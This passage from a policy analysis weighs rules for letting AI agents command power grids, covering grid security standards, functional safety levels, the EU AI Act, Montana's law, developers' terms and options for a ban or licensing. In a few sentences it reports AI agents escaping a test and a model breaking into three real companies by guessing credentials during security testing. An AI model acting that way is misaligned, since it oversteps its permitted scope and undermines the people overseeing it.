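Several low-impact sites can also add up to medium impact when they are controlled from one place. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC's auditors found affiliates and outside companies controlling plants for several generator operators from one control point. Each operator had rated itself low impact, but the combined control point met the criteria for medium. An AI vendor could easily do the same. If it runs agents for 20 small companies with 100 megawatts each, it controls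 2,000 megawatts, which is above the 1,500-megawatt medium-impact threshold for a generation control center.

The vendor's servers may not count as a control center. NERC's long-standing definition refers to facilities that host operating personnel, and a data center running AI agents may have none. FERC approved a revised definition in March 2026. A regulator who wants to prevent this kind of aggregation should make sure the definition covers control without staff.

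### FERC and NERC on AI in late 2026

On October 13, 2026, FERC staff published a report on the year's CIP audits that directly addresses AI. According to Ampyx Cyber's summary, the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks under CIP rules. Companies generally controlled these tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access. The staff linked this issue to the parts of CIP-004 on granting and revoking access, which suggests that they expect companies to manage an AI tool's access much as they manage an employee's.

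Non-public audits of several companies provide useful evidence that AI has reached protected networks at some utilities. They can't show how common the tools are across the industry, and they don't establish that any of the tools can send commands. Companies must follow CIP-004, but the staff's recommendations beyond the standards are voluntary.

NERC has no comparable project on AI. Its roadmap includes a scenario in which poisoned training data causes an automated system to switch transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power, but none of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI. When NERC asked the industry to rank 34 security risks in July 2025, the targeting of AI tools came 18th, while supply chain attacks came first and cloud compromise eighth, as Buchanan reports. NERC received only 88 responses, and about half the respondents complained that the list was too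 long. The survey was also done a year before AI agents broke into real organizations during security tests, so the ranking might be different today.

NERC sent FERC a proposal in November 2026 that is relevant to the AI industry, but it concerns how data centers behave as grid customers, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

### Zones, conduits and security levels

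NERC CIP specifies which duties apply to which of a company's systems, while IEC 62443 provides a method for designing the whole network. Engineers divide the network into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and define the permitted connections between zones, called conduits. Calder might put its EMS in one zone and its agent in another, with a single conduit between them that carries line readings one way and generation commands the other.

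Engineers then set a target security level for each zone and conduit, according to the attacker they want to keep out:

- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 protects against a deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills.
- Level 3 assumes sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems.
- Level 4 assumes the same skills with extensive resources and strong motivation.

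The standard distinguishes between the security level a company wants, the level a product can support, and the level the finished installation reaches. A vendor's certificate shows only what the product can support. Calder could buy a product capable of level 3 and end up with an installation at level 1 because someone left a default password in place.

These levels describe human attackers, but they are also useful for choosing protections against an agent that misbehaves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used more than simple methods to get out of their test. Level 2 therefore looks too weak for the boundary between a capable agent and the EMS, even if Calder has no reason to expect a skilled human attacker.

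NIST's OT security guide, SP 800-82, similarly advises companies to place a buffer network between office systems and OT, so that neither connects directly to the other, and to keep separate login credentials for each. NERC's staff used both IEC 62443 and the NIST guide as benchmarks when they looked for gaps in the CIP standards, so advice that is voluntary today may later become mandatory.

CISA's April 2026 guide for operational technology covers zero trust, an approach that assumes an attacker may already be inside the network. A system checks who or what is making each request and what that account is allowed to do, even if the request comes from a machine on the same network. Many older field controllers accept any correctly formatted command and can't make this check, so a utility may have to put a gateway in front of them. Under zero trust, an AI agent would have its own account,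 separate from any dispatcher's, with permission for only a short list of actions.

All these security frameworks work mainly by keeping out unauthorized people and programs. They offer much less protection from a wrong decision by an authorized system. If Calder's agent tells the western plant to raise its output when output should fall, the command comes from an authorized account, through the approved conduit and in the correct format, so a gateway that checks only those things will let it through.

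### Safety integrity levels and AI

Functional safety standards address whether automatic protections will work when needed, such as a valve that shuts off fuel when a burner's flame goes out or a cutoff that stops a water plant from adding too much chlorine. The general standard is IEC 61508. Engineers apply it and its industry-specific versions more in the gas and chemical industries and in power plants than to transmission lines.

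The standard grades each safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. The limits depend on whether the function acts only occasionally or works all the time.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for occasional use | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
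| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The 2010 edition mentions AI only in its list of techniques for designing safety software. It marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A company may still use the technique where it is not recommended, but should explain why and get its safety assessor's agreement. The entry predates large language models by many years, so it reflects caution about AI but gives an assessor little guidance on a modern agent.

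The larger obstacle is proving that a system is reliable enough. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of continuous use. To show this with 95 percent confidence from operation alone, a company would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. Forty utilities running the same agent could collect those hours in about ten months, but that period might not include a single severe ice storm. The evidence also might not apply to a new version of the model.

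IEC 61508 calls for evidence about how engineers specified, built and reviewed the software. Reviewers can follow the logic of a conventional shutdown program line by line, but they can't do that with the billions of numbers inside a language model. In 2024, the IEC and ISO published a technical report on AI and functional safety, which discusses ways to assess AI systems but sets no requirements.

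The usual solution is to keep AI out of the safety function and let it handle only ordinary control. Even then, the AI can increase how reliable the safety function must be. Suppose the existing controller at a gas compressor station lets the pressure rise dangerously once every ten years, and the company will tolerate an accident once in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. If an AI agent with no connection to the shutdown takes over the controls and lets the pressure rise dangerously once a year, the shutdown may fail only once in 5,000 times, which requires SIL 3.

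## What laws and AI developers' own terms say

The security standards that apply to Calder treat an AI agent much like any other software. The European Union, Montana and South Korea have laws that specifically address AI in critical infrastructure, and the EU's AI Act is the most detailed. None of these laws prohibits utilities from letting an AI system command their equipment. Some AI developers prohibit this in their terms, but they often can't tell when a customer breaks the rule.

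### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others largely alone. It also allows some uses it classes as high-risk, but with extra duties. Point 2 of the Act's main list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, covers AI systems intended as "safety components in the management and operation of" road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or in "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity".

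An AI system can therefore help run a power grid without being high-risk, as long as it isn't a safety component. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory note to the Act on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centers. Software used only for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component.

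According to Jama Software's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*, EU governments used a dam to explain the distinction during the negotiations. The mechanism that opens the dam is part of the management system, while the technology that monitors the water pressure is a safety component. Taken literally, this example would apply the extra duties to an AI system that reads a pressure gauge (degree B) but not to one that releases the water (degree E). A regulator concerned about the physical damage a failure could cause would want nearly the opposite.

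### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the start of the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

Some utilities will gain much more than 16 months. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market on the starting date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Act's notes equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the original compliance assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the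 system's purpose. If a private European utility installs an agent in November 2027 and the developer replaces the underlying model four months later, the utility and its regulator could easily disagree about whether the new model counts, because the agent never had such an assessment.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system can now qualify in two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
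- Its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of areas such as performance optimization, efficiency and automation. The exclusion applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", so it covers the infrastructure list as well as consumer products. But Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

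A system's provider decides its intended purpose, so a vendor can influence the first test through its manuals and marketing. The second test is harder to influence this way. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts software that optimizes a factory's energy use, where a failure may only waste energy, with software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down. Calder's vendor could also describe its agent as an optimizer, but commands sent to the wrong plants would still create a danger by worsening an overload.

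### A forecaster, an adviser and Calder's agent

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's top court can settle what the Act means. The table applies the examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* to four tools, as if Calder operated in the EU.

| Tool | Closest example in the draft | Probable result |
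|---|---|---|
| Next-day demand forecaster, degree B | Demand forecasting, with safety functions handled separately (not high-risk) | Not high-risk |
| Forecaster that feeds five-minute dispatch, degree B | Forecasts of grid imbalances, supervised by a person (not high-risk) | Unclear if nobody reviews the forecasts |
| Control-room adviser, degree C | Outage warnings (not high-risk), or anomaly detection for critical functions (high-risk) | Depends on what it advises on |
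| Calder's agent, degree E | Adjusting traffic lights to suit traffic (high-risk) | Probably high-risk |

The examples are least helpful for systems that advise operators. Under them, a system is high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures, but not if it detects them "so that they are checked by the human operator", although a person makes the decision in both cases. Calder's lawyers could probably keep an assistant that summarizes alarms out of the high-risk class, but one that recommends which line to open looks closer to the high-risk example.

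The Service Desk accepts that a malfunction in imbalance forecasts could affect grid stability and interrupt supply, but it does not class them as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. That is hard to reconcile with a law under which something counts as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. The Service Desk's argument is also weaker if the forecasts go straight into dispatch.

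None of the systems in the electricity examples sends commands to equipment. The vendor could cite the dam example to argue that its agent is part of the management system. But the agent is an add-on, and the grid can function without it because Calder's existing dispatch software can relieve overloads. In the traffic light example, the Commission also treats a system that controls equipment as a safety component. The vendor's argument would be stronger if Calder later retired its older software and came to depend on the agent. Even then, a court should give more weight to the binding text on dangerous failures than to an explanatory note.

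A vendor can't easily avoid high-risk classification by dividing its product into parts. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But under the draft guidelines, AI agents whose linked actions serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). If one agent forecasts the overload, another picks the plants and a third sends the commands, the vendor would have to assess all three together.

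McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that the draft also limits coverage to AI systems whose users the government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU law. A company that controls 250 megawatts of home batteries without that designation would fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a designated utility with a much smaller plant might be covered. The annex doesn't mention designation, so a court might read it more broadly.

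### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act's "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market, which in Calder's case would be the vendor. A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it, make it keep logs, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it safely. For infrastructure, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside inspector, and it registers the system in a national register instead of the EU-wide database.

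The "deployer" is the operator. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists its main duties:

- Follow the provider's instructions.
- Assign competent people to oversee the system.
- Monitor how it works and manage the data that goes into it.
- Keep its logs for at least six months.
- Report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities.

VDE, a German electrical engineering association, points out that the operator must also stop using the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The operator can do so safely only if its fallback still works.

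Under the EU's AI Act, a provider has two days, rather than the usual 15, to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Most breaches of the rules for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the rules for critical infrastructure, even when the same company makes both the AI model and the system built on it. In most other areas, the EU's AI Office now enforces the rules when one company makes both.

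If the developer only supplies the model, it has fewer duties. But it must sign a written agreement with the provider about the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. That agreement would partly make up for Calder's lack of a contract with the developer.

An operator can also become a provider without meaning to. Suppose a European utility buys a general-purpose assistant for office work, and an engineer connects it to the energy management system to adjust generation. If the assistant wasn't already high-risk, the utility takes on the provider's duties because it has changed the assistant's purpose. The original seller must then share its documentation and known failures and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

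That exception gives developers a reason to exclude infrastructure in their terms. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't rely on that exclusion to keep a system out of the high-risk class if its marketing promotes the excluded use. A developer that bans grid control in its terms but advertises it on its website may therefore still be the provider of a high-risk system.

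### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced by Senator Daniel Zolnikov, contained a stronger safeguard than Montana's law now does. It would have required anyone using an AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The user would also have had to test a fallback every year and consider what disruption a shutdown might cause.

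Legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025. The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires the user to write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system" and to consider a recognized framework, such as NIST's, when writing it. The act sets no deadline, so a utility could connect an agent in January, write the policy in December and still argue that it had complied. The act also sets no penalty and doesn't require anyone to test the policy or file it with the state.

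| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to disable the AI system | Required | Not mentioned |
| Tested fallback | Required, with annual review | Not mentioned |
| Risk management policy | Required, including the fallback | Required after deployment |
| Systems covered | Any AI system that controls a facility | Only "critical" AI systems |

The last change matters because the act defines a "critical" system as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but never defines "consequential decision." According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), the act covers 22 types of facility, including power plants and water systems. Calder's agent would probably count as critical, since its commands can overload a line. A chat-based adviser at degree C probably wouldn't, because the act exempts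 tools that answer questions or make recommendations in natural language, as long as their terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, so a transmission company might try to use its existing CIP plans. Those plans may not mention AI, in which case the state would gain nothing from the act.

The rest of the act could make stricter rules harder to adopt. It requires government restrictions on the use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest if they infringe rights to property and free expression. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI system and return a facility to human control as one such interest, but the enacted version lists only the existence of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a regulator could still defend a rule that requires a shutdown switch, though without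 its best argument. A later legislature could also pass a new law.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has since adopted its own Right to Compute Act, so other states are likely to consider the idea. Those that do could restore the wording Montana removed, but they should define a "reasonable" time. It might be one minute for Calder's agent, which acts every five minutes, while a water utility could safely take longer.

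A 2024 California law instead requires the state's emergency services office to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. It doesn't specify what utilities may connect.

### US federal policy

In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It recommends separate responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The department wrote it with an advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

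The framework was voluntary, and it soon lost most of its political support. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the board's creation, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees. A utility's board can still use the framework as a checklist, but it can't assume a federal agency will verify the answers.

The most specific federal rules apply to the government's own systems. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. It presumes AI is "high-impact" when it serves safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as electrical grids and dams. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its users and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply and must stop using systems that fall short, unless a senior official grants a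 waiver.

The memo affects the grid because the federal government owns part of it. The Bonneville Power Administration, part of the Energy Department, runs about three-quarters of the high-voltage lines in its Pacific Northwest territory. If Bonneville bought the agent that Calder's vendor is selling, the memo would require it to test the agent and assess the agent's effects. Calder, as a private company, could connect the same agent to neighboring lines without doing either, although the CIP standards would apply to both Bonneville and Calder.

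No federal statute appears to set conditions for connecting an AI model to a privately owned grid. The government can act quickly against a particular model, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. That order restricted who could use them but did not address what equipment the models could control.

States that want to fill the gap also face some legal risk. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a state would lose its rule only if a court or Congress overrode it. A state regulator could reduce the risk by writing its rule as an ordinary condition on utilities instead of a rule about AI companies, since states have regulated utilities for more than a century.

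### South Korea and Great Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, treats an AI system as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in certain areas, including energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities. The system doesn't have to be a safety component, so a Korean regulator could avoid much of the European argument about whether AI used in dams and traffic lights counts as one.

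Companies that develop high-impact AI, or offer products and services based on it, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, have people supervise it, and keep records. A power company that only uses a vendor's product may count as a user and be exempt from these duties. The penalties are also small. A company that ignores a government order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

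Great Britain has relied on guidance. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, published advice in May 2025 on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. The advice creates no new duties, but energy companies still have to meet their existing license conditions when they use AI. For a company like Calder, that would leave the decision mostly with its own board.

### What the developers' terms allow

The terms a utility's AI supplier sets may be stricter than the law. The table shows the main clauses in four large developers' terms. Developers revise these terms often, so a utility's board should read the version in force when it signs.

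| Developer and document | What the clause prohibits | Effect on Calder's agent at degree E |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies of October 2025 | Automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review | Probably barred |
| Anthropic, usage policy of September 2025 | Attacking critical infrastructure or gaining unauthorized access to it | Not clearly barred |
| Google, standard cloud contract | Uses where a failure could be expected to cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment | Probably barred |
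| Meta, license for its Llama models | Operating critical infrastructure, as one of several activities that risk death or injury | Barred |

OpenAI's clause sets its limit between degrees D and E. It allows the agent to propose a 50-megawatt shift if a dispatcher reviews it, but it doesn't specify how careful the review must be. A dispatcher who approves the shift by reflex during a flood of alarms might therefore satisfy the contract. The vendor could also argue that no single adjustment is high-stakes.

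Anthropic's clause is aimed at attackers. The policy also requires human review in some sensitive fields, such as law and health care, but infrastructure isn't one of them. A utility with full authority to connect Claude to its own equipment doesn't seem to breach the policy by doing so. This gap matters because an agent built on an Anthropic model caused the AISI incident in July 2026.

Google's contract gives nuclear facilities and air traffic control as examples but doesn't name the power grid. An agent that can overload a transmission line seems to fit the contract's general description, but a demand forecaster probably doesn't. Google works with utilities on forecasting, which is consistent with that reading.

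Meta's wording is the broadest. Its license prohibits uses "related to" operating critical infrastructure, which could cover even an adviser at degree C. A utility could argue that the clause covers only activities that endanger people, which would allow forecasts and paperwork.

### How developers enforce their terms

A developer that hosts its model can scan requests automatically and warn a customer or close its account. Scanning works best on requests that look harmful, such as one for help breaking into a substation. Calder's agent would send line readings and receive proposed plant outputs, and this traffic might look the same as a simulation. The developer would also see the vendor's account rather than Calder's, so a strict clause may go unenforced for years.

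Sudden enforcement could also disrupt utilities. If OpenAI discovered that a vendor was running degree E agents for 12 utilities, it could suspend the vendor's account, and all 12 would lose their agents on the same day. The utilities might not know they depended on a prohibited use. Calder should therefore ask its vendor for the developer's written permission, naming the use and the degree of access, and for a promise of notice before any suspension.

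Developers can do even less about models that run on a utility's own machines. Meta's license ends if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta has no routine way to detect a breach. Many other open-weight models have licenses that don't restrict infrastructure uses. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 under a standard open-source license, and several leading Chinese developers have used similar licenses. A vendor blocked by one company's terms can use one of these models instead.

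The terms also do little for people harmed by a failure. Standard business contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic have capped most of the developer's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If Calder's vendor paid $2 million in that year and a faulty agent caused $500 million in losses, the vendor could normally recover no more than about $2 million from the developer. Calder would have to claim against the vendor, which might not have the money.

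A regulator can't enforce a developer's terms, because it isn't a party to the contract. But it can ask each utility to show that the developer permits the proposed use. A refusal to give written permission for degree E is useful evidence of how far the developer trusts its own model.

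## Choosing between a ban, a licence and the operator's discretion

Calder's board can currently accept or refuse the vendor's agent without asking a regulator. A legislature could take that choice away by banning AI systems from commanding critical infrastructure, permanently or until someone shows they are safe. It could also have a regulator license each use or each developer. If no government acts, the decision stays with the operator, which still has to follow existing security standards.

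In the United States, several bodies could make the rule. Congress could cover every sector at once. FERC can order NERC to write a standard for the bulk power system, though that usually takes years. A state can set reliability rules for its own utilities as long as they don't conflict with NERC's. Its utility commission usually oversees local distribution lines, which most NERC standards don't cover.

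### Proposals for a ban

One of the earlier proposals is in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The paper's summary advises against letting AI systems oversee critical infrastructure unless someone has proved them safe. The body gives a narrower rule, to keep AI out of places where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible. Calder's agent fails the first test because nobody has proved it safe, but it could pass the second if Calder's older dispatch software stays ready to take over.

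Later in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 co-authors asked governments to prepare for exceptionally capable future models. They wanted governments to have powers including licensing the development of such models and restricting their autonomy in "key societal roles". Running a power grid is surely such a role, but a restriction on autonomy could still let an agent propose commands for a person to approve.

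These authors have since concentrated on the models themselves. Hendrycks co-wrote a 2025 strategy paper that deals mostly with deterrence between states and with keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. In October 2025, Bengio and Hinton signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Neither document gives utility regulators a more detailed rule for control rooms.

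The most prominent American bill also targets models. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal would pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, also proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break it. Their summary doesn't mention power grids. A utility could give an older, weaker model open-ended control of its breakers without breaking the ban, but using a banned model might be a crime even for a low-risk task such as summarizing meetings.

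In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban goes too far. He is open to a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and wants a federal AI agency.

Another proposal, the Limits to AI Act, comes from CASSE, a group that campaigns against continued economic growth. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents it as a response to the threat of uncontrollable AI and the energy, water and pollution costs of data centers, some of which can already draw 2 gigawatts. Limiting the power data centers draw from the grid may be worthwhile, but it wouldn't settle whether an AI system should be allowed to control the grid.

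### The case for a ban

A utility can earn back the money it loses to a bad forecast, but a long blackout can kill people. Texas counted 246 deaths from the freeze of February 2021, many of them from the cold. AI didn't cause the power outages during that freeze, but supporters of a ban can fairly ask why anyone should add a new risk of blackouts before knowing how large it is.

The risk would have to be very small to be worth taking. Suppose Calder's agent saves $2 million a year more than conventional software would, and the worst thing it can do is black out all of Calder's customers for a day. At 4,000 megawatts, they would go without 96,000 megawatt-hours. If each megawatt-hour is worth $10,000 to them, a figure within the range planners use, the loss is $960 million. The agent saves more than it loses only if it causes such a blackout less often than about once in 480 years. To show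 this from experience with 95 percent confidence, utilities would need about three times as long, or 1,440 years of operation, without such a blackout. Even 40 utilities running the same agent would need 36 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

But the result depends heavily on the worst case. Suppose the plants' own controls keep the agent's commands so small that the worst outcome is a four-hour outage of 250 megawatts. The loss would be $10 million, and the agent could cause one such outage every five years and still break even. Fifteen utilities could show in a single year that outages are no more frequent than that. This assumes that the limits hold and that a small outage doesn't set off a larger one. The argument from irreversible harm therefore supports a ban on open-ended control (degree F) much more strongly than a ban on tightly limited commands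 (degree E).

The 2026 security tests also helped the case for a ban. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Google model entered the systems of three real companies during a test, after finding information online and guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a pause so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Their statements were about building stronger models and don't show that current ones would fail at dispatch. Still, a regulator can reasonably hesitate when the suppliers are asking for more time.

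Waiting to regulate may also make it harder to change course. In an agenda the Carnegie Endowment published in December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats since. They expect AI to displace human labor gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They don't treat this as a reason to halt adoption. They think the momentum behind AI can help fund the resilience measures they propose, but only for a limited time.

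A ban on AI commands is also easy to check. If an auditor finds that an AI system's account can open a breaker, the utility has broken the rule, and nobody has to judge how good the model is.

### The case against a ban

A ban can easily cover too much. If it used the broad definition of AI in New York's order, it would prohibit ordinary demand-forecasting software. Read literally, that definition might even cover the conventional controller that shuts down a gas compressor station when the pressure gets too high. Legislators would do better to name what they want to stop, such as a general-purpose model that sends commands without approval.

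Even a ban on commands could block useful security tools. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It makes 18 recommendations, and one of its three themes is enabling AI-based cyber defenses in operational technology. Companies in the coalition sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in this advice. A legislature could still exempt narrow defensive actions, such as disconnecting an infected workstation.

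A ban on connections also does nothing to stop attackers from using AI against infrastructure. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in a 2024 workshop report that AI threatens infrastructure both when the systems operators install fail and when outsiders use AI maliciously.

Opponents also warn that a ban will lead people to hide their use of AI. This is a serious problem when staff use AI for advice, because those who already use chatbots without approval would have another reason to hide it. It is less of a problem when AI sends commands, because an agent can't do that until the utility gives it access.

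The benefits lost to a ban depend on how broad it is. Most of the measured gains so far have come from forecasts and conventional automation, so a ban limited to general-purpose models that send commands would give up little today. But it could give up much more in ten years, and a permanent ban sets no date for reconsidering it.

### What would end a temporary ban

A ban "until safety is shown" avoids that problem only if the law states what evidence would end the ban and who decides. Requiring that a system never cause a serious failure would make the ban permanent, because no system will meet that standard. If a vendor's own test report is enough, the ban may end within weeks.

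A workable clause would name a use, the evidence required for it, the body that decides and a date for review. For example, Congress could bar general-purpose models from sending commands to power generators without approval until FERC finds that, for commands of a stated size, the models cause no more harm than the software they replace. Congress could also require FERC to publish and explain its decision by the end of 2029.

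If a ban is lifted for every utility on the same day, many of them may connect the same popular model within a few months, before anyone has seen how it behaves in a storm. With licences, a regulator can approve four utilities, wait a year, and then decide about the rest.

### Rules that keep a person in charge

Some people in the industry want a fixed line between advice and control. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, proposed four rules in Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure*, a post from February 2025:

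1. An AI model may advise a person but may never make an operational decision itself.
2. The person can't face a time limit after which the model decides.
3. If the person makes no decision, the model may not object.
4. No company policy may oblige the person to accept the advice.

Alrich would leave millisecond decisions to the relays and programmable controllers that make them now. Of the four rules, the second stops a vendor from describing an agent as supervised if it acts after 30 seconds without a reply. The third goes too far if it also forbids reminders, since Calder's dispatchers would want a second warning if a line was still overloaded five minutes after the first. The fourth is the easiest to overlook, but a dispatcher whose employer punishes every refusal isn't much of a check on the model.

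The rules would allow Calder's agent at degree D, but they don't ensure that the dispatcher has time to think, because the line keeps heating whether or not the software sets a deadline.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation, proposes "bright-line criteria" that depend on the kind of AI and on how critical the controlled system is. The briefing supports research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, and the participants came from NERC, Idaho National Laboratory and control equipment companies such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. It isn't an official position of the society.

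| Controlled system | Generative AI | Machine learning that engineers can test as deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Highest criticality, such as a high-impact control center | A person decides | May act alone |
| Middle criticality | A person decides | May act alone |
| Lowest criticality | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The briefing draws its bright line between the highest and middle rows, but for generative AI the permission changes only between the middle and lowest rows. A regulator who copied the scheme would need to fix this mismatch. Calder's control center is almost certainly in the highest row, so the agent could propose commands but not send them.

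The scheme depends on whether software is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small deterministic program will do only what they intended. The briefing reports that some experts put the limit for such proofs at about 20,000 lines of code. A generative model is far too complex to be proved safe this way, and its answers to the same input can vary.

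But a deterministic system can still be wrong every time, and turning off most of the randomness in a language model can leave an agent that repeats the same mistake more consistently. Some other machine-learning controllers are also large neural networks, which engineers can't check line by line. Whether a system uses generative AI or another kind of machine learning is therefore a rough guide to how much testing it needs, but doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it could do.

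One of the briefing's own scenarios shows a limit of human approval. A machine-learning forecast overstates how much power an electric vehicle charging station can safely draw. An AI assistant passes the advice on to a control-room operator, who accepts it, and the overloaded local line disconnects. A person was in the loop, as the criteria require for generative AI, but the investigators in the scenario conclude that software checks against live SCADA data could have prevented the failure.

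### Licensing a use or a developer

Under a developer licence, the regulator would approve a model once for all utilities. This would save work, and the developer can supply evidence that no utility has. But a model that is harmless when it only gives advice can be dangerous when it acts on its own, and the regulator would approve it without knowing anything about the vendor's software or the plants it would be connected to. Small developers might also be unable to afford the process, so more utilities would depend on the same few models.

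A licence for each use would cover the actual connection, including the equipment, the permitted commands and the fallback, but it would take much more staff time to run. Suppose 40 utilities apply to connect agents that all use the same model, and each review takes 300 hours, with 200 spent on the model and 100 on the local connection. If the regulator reviews each application from scratch, it needs 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time reviewers for a year. If it reviews the model once and each connection separately, it needs 200 + (40 × 100), or 4,200 hours, and each licence can refer to a shared file on the model. The regulator would have to repeat at least some of this work for each new model version.

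Nuclear power provides a precedent for licensing software that nobody can fully prove correct. As *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* recounts, American nuclear plants replaced circuit boards in some safety-related controls with small computers running programs of well over 20,000 lines. Companies explained in their license applications how performance testing would replace formal proof, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the upgrades. Those programs did a fixed job, so testers knew what to look for, but an agent built on a general-purpose model would be harder to license.

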